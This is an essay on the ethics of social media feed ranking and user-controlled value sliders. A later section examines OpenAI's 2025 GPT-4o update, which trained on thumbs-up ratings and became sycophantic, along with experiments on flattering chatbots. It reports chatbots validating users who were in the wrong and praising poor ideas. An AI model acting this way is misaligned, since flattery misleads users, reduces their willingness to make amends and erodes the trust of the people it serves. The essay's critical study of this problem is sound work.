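In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, which means arranging choices so that people tend to do better while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which seems to avoid the need for anyone else to speak for them.

By this standard, a feed that gives replies less weight is acceptable if users who try it prefer the result and can easily go back. A designer's view that celebrity gossip is trivial is not enough reason to demote it. A company can roughly test whether users prefer the new feed by giving them both versions and asking.

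It is hard to decide when to ask users what they prefer, because their answers can change. People in the recommendation experiment preferred one kind of article while choosing and reading and another when looking back, and both judgements were their own. Preferences can also adapt to what people get, so users may come to like either a calm feed or a combative one, depending on which they are given. Sunstein accepted in a later reply to Sugden that in such cases Thaler and Sunstein's rule may approve several arrangements. The designer then has to choose among them on other grounds. The rule therefore works well for people who have a clear aim and keep missing it, like the participants who set limits on their own phone use, but helps less with someone who is content either way.

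Thaler and Sunstein's case against leaving things alone is stronger. *Nudge* opens with a woman who runs school cafeterias and discovers that the order of the dishes changes what children take. She has to put the food in some order. She could try to give the children what they would choose on their own, but this has no clear meaning if their choices depend on the order.

X has more posts than anyone can read, and the clicks it counts depend on what it has already shown. Newest-first order isn't neutral either, because it favours people who post all day. Ranking by clicks is therefore a decision X makes for its users, and it keeps revising that decision. According to Mick, the company changed the weight of a "not interested" click four times between August and December 2026. A critic who calls it paternalistic to lower the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 would need to explain how users chose 13.5.

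Someone must choose how to rank a feed, but some choices respect users more than others. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit first still sells cake, but users can't notice a post that the feed has dropped altogether. Rankings can also differ between users, and the company need not be the one to pick them. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, ask why companies should get to decide how people experience their apps at all. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have built a browser tool that lets users weight the values in their own feeds, though it offers only Schwartz's values.

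## Feeds ranked by values that users set themselves

A company can let users set their own values instead of guessing which ones they hold. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried this on people's own X feeds with their browser tool, which uses Schwartz's 19 values. A language model classifies each post by the values it expresses, the user decides how much each value should count, and the tool reorders the feed.

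### From sliders to a feed

The tool works in five steps.

1. A browser extension collects posts from the user's "For You" feed, roughly 200 at a time, and leaves out the advertisements.
2. GPT-4o reads each post's text, pictures and links, and scores the post from 0 to 6 on every value. Its instructions contain a definition of each value and two posts that the researchers scored by hand.
3. The user moves a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), in steps of 0.25. Untouched sliders stay at 0.
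4. The tool multiplies each of a post's scores by the user's weight for that value and adds up the products.
5. It sorts the posts by their totals. Posts with equal totals keep the order X gave them.

These feeds use the same kind of weighted sum as platforms do, but they add up values instead of predicted clicks, and the user sets the weights. For example, a user might set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and dominance to −1.

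| Post | Caring | Achievement | Dominance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collects for a food bank | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A founder boasts of crushing the competition | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| A bus company announces a new timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A politician demands obedience | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The boast and the bus timetable tie, so they stay in X's order. Ties are common when a user moves only one slider, because most posts score 0 on any given value. A post scores 0 whether it contradicts the value or has nothing to do with it, so the caring slider can raise the food bank post but can't push a post that mocks the poor below the timetable.

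On a scale of 0 to 6, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater's scores differed from the other raters' by 1.07. So the model matches human ratings about as well as a single rater does, though an error of nearly a point is large on this scale.

### Can people tell which feed is theirs?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with American X users. Participants saw two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side, one in X's order and one in the tool's, and had to identify the tool's feed. Each person did this four times with fresh posts. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

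In March 2025, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and each feed followed one of the values they had ranked highest. That July, another 250 people set their own sliders. Depending on their group, they could move one slider, up to two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19.

| What the feed followed | Correct choices | As if people knew the answer in |
|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% of trials |
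| One slider the user had moved | 72.6% | 45% of trials |
| Several sliders the user had moved | 61.5% | 23% of trials |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that people who didn't know the answer guessed at random. With several sliders, they would have known the answer in 23 trials out of 100 and guessed correctly in half of the other 77, for a total of 61.5 correct answers. So people could usually recognise a feed built on one value, but they often failed to recognise one built on the mixture they had chosen themselves. Moving even more sliders made little further difference.

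Some values were much easier to spot than others. People recognised 90 per cent of the feeds ranked by caring, 62 per cent of those ranked by independent action and 47 per cent of those ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others. The last figure is no better than guessing, although only 17 people had that value among their four.

Neither experiment tested which feed people would rather use. Participants could recognise a feed that matched their chosen values without enjoying it, and they saw their feeds in a single session, with a 50-cent bonus for getting all four right. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that only a longer study could show whether people would choose such a feed over X's.

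### What the sliders changed

For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the researchers compared each person's feed with X's own order. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.06, which means that the rankings agreed on about 53 pairs in every 100.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but their result supports a weaker criticism. It shows that X orders posts by something other than those values. Alphabetical order would also give a correlation near zero, and nobody would think it served users better. The comparison also covers only posts that X had already selected, so if X had left out most of the posts a user would value, the tool could not bring them back.

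The new feeds contained more of every group of values, since the tool ranks posts that express values the user likes above posts that express no particular value. Self-transcendence, the group that includes caring and tolerance, increased most in strength, by 4.47 out of a possible 42.4, compared with 1.27 for self-enhancement.

People's slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. Thirteen other people talked through their choices while using the tool, and their comments suggested why. One turned up the "achievement" slider to get more news about artificial intelligence. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down, because people on Twitter were "just going to amplify the worst part of it". Such choices favour sliders over a questionnaire, because a company using only the second person's questionnaire would have shown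 them more posts about nature.

### When researchers choose the aim

Other researchers have changed people's feeds without asking them to set anything. Piccardi and others reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign to find out whether hostile political posts make people feel colder towards the other party. *Science* published their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), in November 2025.

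Participants consented to the study and installed a browser extension. Each time they opened their recommended feed, X sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension passed the text to the researchers' server, where one program picked out the political posts and another scored them for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. Before the posts appeared on the screen, the extension moved the hostile ones down the feed for some participants and up for others.

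Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about two points warmer, and those who saw more ended up about two points cooler. The shift was small, but the researchers produced it in ten days by changing only the order of posts. The Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and others may have found no such effect because it replaced the whole ranking, which changed many things at once.

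Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing, because they were wary of censorship, and that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". Keeping every post partly answers the worry about censorship, but people can't object to a change they don't notice. Participants had at least agreed to take part in a study, whereas a company could adopt the same ranking without telling anyone.

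A feed that users control avoids that problem, but it may not reduce hostility. Users don't have to turn up "tolerance", and the people in the Twitter audit wanted to keep the attacks on their opponents. Sliders also don't help the people attacked in hostile posts, because they can't change other users' settings.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which users could change how much of a value they see, but only within limits drawn from the whole population. If the lower limit were the tenth percentile, someone could reduce tolerance in their feed no further than the point where nine users in ten saw more of it. They also mention "bridging" algorithms, which select posts that express an opposing value but many people appreciate anyway. Somebody other than the user would still have to set the limits or decide what counts as a bridge.

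### Choosing news for somebody else

People sometimes take others into account when they design a feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 in late 2024 and then interviewed 20 of them. Participants said they wanted high-quality news, but in a mock feed they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers unreliable.

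Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed such a gap. The researchers left out the other four because they wanted to know how people understand the gap, not how common it is. The interviews therefore provide no evidence about young people who are content with what they click on. Those interviewed mostly blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement before quality. They had done the clicking themselves, so they had a motive to blame something else, but they may still be right.

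The researchers then asked participants to act as designers and build a feed for an imaginary person, partly so that they would feel less pressure to look good. Participants put accuracy and diversity of views first, but also kept some posts because they would entertain that person or suit that person's interests. They judged these feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and NewsGuard rated the sources as more reliable.

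Participants also considered the imaginary person's relationships and circumstances, and what was appropriate for people to see in a space they share with others. The task prompted that last question by giving them somebody else to choose for, which a slider for one's own feed doesn't do. It therefore can't show how much weight they would give to other people when setting up their own feeds. It also made them act as paternalists, attributing values to someone who couldn't correct them. Twenty people are too few to show how common any of these concerns is, but their responses do show that some users think of a feed as more than a private matter.

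### Topics to edit, and an aim to accept

The controls that large companies now offer are simpler. In October 2025, Instagram began testing "Your Algorithm" on Reels, its short-video feed. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes a panel where people can add or remove topics and watch sample videos for each. Instagram extended the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. The list starts with topics that Instagram has inferred from the user's activity (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

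Facebook went further in October 2026 by letting users type what they want to see more or less of, which changes the feed at once, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked.

The follow-up question is an improvement because the "Not interested" button records different reasons in the same way. A person who presses it under a video from a war may be tired of the subject, or may want to follow the war without seeing the cruelty in that video. A sentence of explanation can show which reason applies.

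But these tools mainly let users change topics. Meta still sets the weights for comments, shares and viewing time, and decides what counts as a successful feed. Someone who adds gardening and removes politics may find that the gardening posts at the top are the ones that start arguments. A Facebook user can type "no arguments, please", but Facebook decides how to interpret the request and how much weight to give it against a prediction that the user will comment.

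Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes such tools as a way for companies to boost engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume. Both the user and the company gain when the user wants cricket instead of politics, but their interests diverge when the user wants to spend less time on the app.

The controls may attract few users, since most people have ignored earlier ones. Instagram seems aware of the problem. In June 2026 its head, Adam Mosseri, described plans to make the panel easier to find, such as letting people drag down the home screen to open it, though he said of the plans that "some might not work". Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the experiments still leave out some of users' biggest requests.

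Letting users change the aim as well is technically possible. DiResta and Kramer present MySky, a Bluesky feed that Renée DiResta built with Jonathan Stray. Users can see and adjust each stage of the ranking. They choose what share of candidate posts comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have shown interest in, and posts popular across the network. They can also set how much weight predicted engagement gets relative to how "constructive" a post is. Its makers say MySky has more than 60,000 daily users.

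MySky's source sliders share a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others, and users have to face trade-offs over where their posts come from. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people turn up all 19 values together, and concede that this hid some of the conflicts between those values. MySky's makers still chose what counts as constructive and set the defaults, and DiResta and Stray themselves point out the "tremendous power" of defaults.

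### Why control may need an explanation

Brown's philosophical argument for both control and explanation is that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse and when they understand themselves. Feeds that rank by clicks ignore second-order desires, which makes it harder for people to act on the desires they endorse, so users need ways to state what they want. Brown considers options including surveys, "middleware" (rival ranking services that users could plug into their accounts), and programs that users could instruct in conversation. Facebook's new prompt is a modest version of the last idea.

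The argument about self-understanding is less familiar. People learn who they are partly from others, such as a friend who says they would make a good manager. Brown thinks recommendations can do something similar, and cites the BBC journalist Ellie House. Before House realised she was bisexual, Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters to her, and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. These recommendations led her to ask whether she was bisexual, though she still had to answer that herself.

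A recommendation can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family but considers herself progressive. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and begins to avoid her relatives. In fact, she sees the posts because many Muslims live in her part of London. Farah needed to know why the posts were there. More control would not have helped her, because she could have removed the topic and still believed something false about herself.

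For this reason, Brown thinks a company that tells users "people like you enjoyed this" should also say whether "like you" refers to their behaviour, their location or something else, and how much each counts. Instagram's list of inferred topics meets part of this demand by showing users how the system has classified them, but it doesn't give the reasons. Engineers can build the ranking from parts that people can understand, or they can add an explanation to a complicated model afterwards, though that explanation may not show how the model really works. Brown admits that nobody yet knows how to explain the most sophisticated recommenders.

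Brown also raises the objection that more control might have kept House from learning something important. If she had specified exactly what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. Brown answers that a service can tell users about a pattern and ask what they want done about it. For instance, it could mention that they often engage with posts popular among gay and bisexual people, and offer more of them. That would preserve the chance of discovery, though a user might reasonably prefer that a company not infer anything about their sexuality.

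Critics point out that most people ignore controls. Brown replies that the evidence for this concerns buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", and that more ambitious tools might do better. That was a fair reply when nobody had tried such tools on a large scale. Facebook now accepts requests in plain language, so it could test whether Brown is right.

### Where declared values come from

Sliders, topic lists and conversations all rely on what users say they want, but years of scrolling may have shaped their answers. If so, a company that follows users' declared values may only be giving them more of what earlier feeds led them to value.

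The political theorist Jon Elster described the general problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, because people unknowingly adjust them to what they can get. He asked why we should judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants if the arrangement has shaped those wants.

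Asking users what they want may not reveal that a feed has changed their preferences, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a user wants politics to make up 20 per cent of their feed, but a feed ranked by engagement makes it 60 per cent. Each month, the share they want moves a fifth of the way towards the share they see. After a year they want 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.8¹² = 0.57, or 57 per cent. If the company then asks them and follows their answer, politics falls from 60 to 57 per cent and stays there, because the feed now matches what they want. If the original feed had shown 10 per cent politics, the same user would have ended up wanting about 11 per cent. They would be equally satisfied in both cases, so the company could not learn from a satisfaction survey which feed had been better for them.

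The figure of a fifth per month is only an assumption, and it is probably much too high for broad values. Piccardi and others moved people's feelings by only two points out of a hundred. According to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, Schwartz regards values as fairly stable, although life events and changing media habits can shift them. The objection is therefore stronger against lists of topics than against someone's commitment to tolerance. It applies especially to Instagram's panel, where users edit a list drawn from their past behaviour in the app.

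"Value Capture" (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes another way a system can change what people value. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate their thinking. Someone who wants to be healthy buys a step counter and ends up caring about steps. Someone joins Twitter to exchange ideas and after a while judges their ideas by the likes they get. That Twitter user may sincerely set "reputation" high on the sliders, and a feed ranked by that setting would reinforce the change.

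Sliders could themselves lead to value capture, because people have to turn what they care about into 19 numbers under headings that somebody else chose. Nguyen objects that people who adopt ready-made measures stop working out for themselves what their values mean, and that institutions usually design the measures for their own purposes, such as making people easy to compare. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty and suggest letting people describe their values in ordinary language, with conditions such as wanting "caring" only in political posts, or letting communities supply their own values.

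Defenders of user control can reply that every preference is shaped by outside influences, including parents, teachers and friends. Few would say that someone doesn't really love music because their mother taught them the piano. Brown gives the example of an unhappy lawyer who discovers a wish to paint only when a colleague asks about the future. The conversation helped to create the wish, but the lawyer can still examine it and make it their own. By this standard, influence discredits a preference only if the person would reject the preference after learning how it came about. Explanation therefore matters more, because people can't examine an influence they don't know about, and the participants in the *Science* experiment could not have noticed theirs.

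The objection also applies at least as strongly to clicks. If feeds have shaped what people say about their values in a quiet moment, they have presumably also shaped what people tap while using the feed. The objection does not justify companies ignoring what users say either, since the companies would then be speaking for users' real selves, as Berlin feared.

Elster's distinction between adapting to circumstances and learning through experience suggests a way to find out more. Someone who prefers the country while living in the country, but the city while living in the city, is probably adapting if their preference reverses with every move. If they have tried both and prefer the city wherever they live, they have probably learned something about themselves. Researchers could apply this to feeds by giving people several weeks with each kind, in varying order, and asking after each period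 which they would rather keep. Single-session experiments can't do this. MySky could supply some of the evidence, because its users can switch back and forth between engaging and constructive posts. They are an unusual group, though, because they sought out a feed with sliders.

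## ChatGPT's 2025 update trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

People who distrust click data usually propose asking users instead. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that let users rate its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings a new role in training GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The updated version praised users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

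OpenAI published two explanations of the update's sycophancy, the field's word for a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they feel, even when something else would help them more. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the end of April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail.

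### What the ratings were added to

After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI has it write its own answers and scores them. This score is called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that get a high one. The reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts, as Facebook's staff had to decide how many likes a comment was worth.

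The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

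An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. After the update, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose the main signal prefers a frank answer and users prefer a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | Likely approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 40% |
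|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This will probably lose money" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| "This has potential" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once approval counts for more than a third of the reward. If two separate changes each shift a fifth of the weight towards approval, staff who test them one at a time will see the frank answer score higher both times, but with both changes in place the flattering answer will. OpenAI has not published the real weights, so these figures are illustrative.

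It is hard to say how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the shift. The May account gives them as an example of what changed and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it reports no test of the same update without them. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' approval in another way. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and the company trained the model on their choices.

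ChatGPT was already flattering users before the April update. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Training on thumbs-up ratings therefore probably made an existing fault much worse.

### Approval in the moment

A thumbs-up records a deliberate judgement because users choose to give it after seeing the answer, whereas readers click on a headline before they know what the article contains. That makes a thumbs-up closer to a stated preference than most of what X or Facebook counts.

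But people usually rate an answer right after reading it, which is often too early to judge advice. Someone who asks how to confront their boss finds out whether the advice was good after the confrontation, and few people are likely to scroll back and change their rating. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record why the person chose it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices solving technical problems, describes a participant who brought a mistaken theory to a chatbot. The participant ignored the chatbot's correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, because they still believed the correction was false. If a company trained a model on that rating, the model would learn to correct people less.

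Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them, and OpenAI didn't say in either of its two accounts how many do. These users help shape the default model for everyone else. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

Approval is probably also a riskier target for a chatbot than for a feed, because a feed's ranking algorithm can only choose among existing posts. A chatbot writes its own answers, so training can push it towards whatever wording people approve of most, including exaggerated compliments.

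### Testing approval with approval

OpenAI first tested candidate versions offline, on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's own Model Spec already forbade it, warning that sycophancy "erodes trust", as quoted by Fortune.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of people who still have the old one. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the answers of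 one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This was weaker evidence than it looked, because thumbs-up ratings had helped to train HH. A test that counted those ratings would tend to favour HH whether or not its answers were better. The researchers who rebuilt Twitter feeds from users' answers had the same problem when they also used those answers to measure satisfaction, but they weren't deciding whether to release anything.

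Before each release, experienced staff also talk to the candidate model at length, a check that doesn't depend on users' approval and that OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on what they found in HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated people in over-the-top language, and employees opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI says some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper's sources are right, the company had correctly diagnosed the problem before launch but gave more weight to the numbers, whereas by OpenAI's account it had only a vague unease to weigh against them.

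OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it called "the wrong call" in its May account. It released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night staff changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the March version, which took about a day.

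The users in the live comparison disagreed with the users who complained. Perhaps the complainers were a different sort of person, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal" users. It may also matter that testers saw their compliments alone. Being called a genius is less pleasant once thousands of other people post screenshots showing that ChatGPT called them geniuses too. This is a guess, but it would explain how a comparison between separate individuals missed a problem that became obvious within two days.

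OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy from then on, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when live comparisons look good. This allows its staff to overrule what users appear to like.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

Controlled experiments suggest that the people in OpenAI's test weren't unusual. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often. The comparison included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. According to an earlier version of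 the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, months before the thumbs-up update.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after agreement than after disagreement, on scales from 1 to 7.

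| | Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own past conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

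People rated the agreeing chatbot's advice as better and wanted more of it, but it made them less willing to make peace. They also trusted that chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is the most realistic case. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had agreed. These messages are stronger evidence than the rating scales because they are closer to actual behaviour.

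Many participants described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct behaviour data by asking people to reflect. In the two-selves model of feeds, the problem is impulse, but these participants considered their ratings and were mistaken about what they were rating.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite.

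Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by using a second program to remove validating language from its answers. In one of their five studies, 500 people with a personal problem talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. The one that agreed was the one 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study, participants said they looked for understanding and recognition mainly from people close to them, and much less from an AI.

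The longest of these studies lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people, some of whom talked to no chatbot. Those with the agreeing chatbot ended up almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They also rated their real social life slightly lower than people with the neutral chatbot did, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, but a thumbs-up could not record this kind of effect, because it concerns conversations with other people.

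People do not necessarily prefer more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two flattered users to different degrees. In separate tests in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the most flattering one 9 per cent. Participants nevertheless gave the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the four versions for comments on emails they had written, and the finished emails were about equally good.

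Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so no participant chose a false answer over a true one shown beside it.

The strongest evidence against the gloomier reading is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and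 Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive these people further apart.

The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less keen to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

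These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a frank one. Advice that favours the user could easily be better than no advice but worse than frank advice. The topics also differ, and people have less pride at stake in an investment than in a row with their sister.

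Together, the experiments suggest that people like roughly as much agreement as they are used to. They rate a chatbot lower when it agrees much less, while extra flattery helps little or even puts them off. This fits the public reaction to OpenAI's updates. Users complained that the April update flattered them too much and, a few months later, that its successor flattered them too little. The finding fits OpenAI's own live comparison less well, because the more flattering version won.

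### What OpenAI says it optimises for

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, that it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions, and would help people think through a question like whether to leave a boyfriend instead of answering it. OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

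In the statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. This is a better measure than minutes spent, since people open an app more deliberately than they keep scrolling. But HH had raised daily return, and OpenAI had withdrawn it as a mistake. In the *Science* experiments, too, people were keener to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. A return visit shows that someone expects to benefit, but flattery can raise that expectation without making the chatbot more useful.

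Heavy use may even be a warning sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but frequent use is still poor evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

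OpenAI cared a great deal about whether users came back. On the day of the August statement, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announcing that it was on track for 700 million weekly users. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Jin's 2026 Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*, adds that the company had aimed to reach the billion by the end of 2025 and that it also missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in 2026.

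A more useful chatbot should attract more people, so growth targets are compatible with the August statement, but staff knew of another way to reach them. In December 2025 Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal report that Low reposted. He gave the example of reaching the top of LM Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on such signals had shown little improvement in OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, but visitors to LM Arena loved them. One person who had worked on the model called the effect on daily use "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI replies that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances feedback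 against expert review and safety testing.

In its August statement, OpenAI says its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term. That is plausible for subscriptions, but advertisers pay to reach people whether or not the conversation helped them, so advertisements would give OpenAI a new reason to want more and longer conversations. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company put improving ChatGPT ahead of its work on advertising. It delayed that work because of competition from Google and Anthropic. The advertisements will be worth more if ChatGPT is holding more conversations when they arrive.

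### Who ruled against flattery?

OpenAI had written its rule against flattery before the April update, so in one sense the company decided which priorities counted, and withdrawing the update merely enforced the rule. But OpenAI had set the rule aside when the testers liked HH, and returned to it when other users complained. In August 2025, it released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Scores of users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

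In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports the company's figure that 0.1 per cent of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". The percentage is a poor measure of how many people wanted the old model, because the total includes free users, although only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it over the default.

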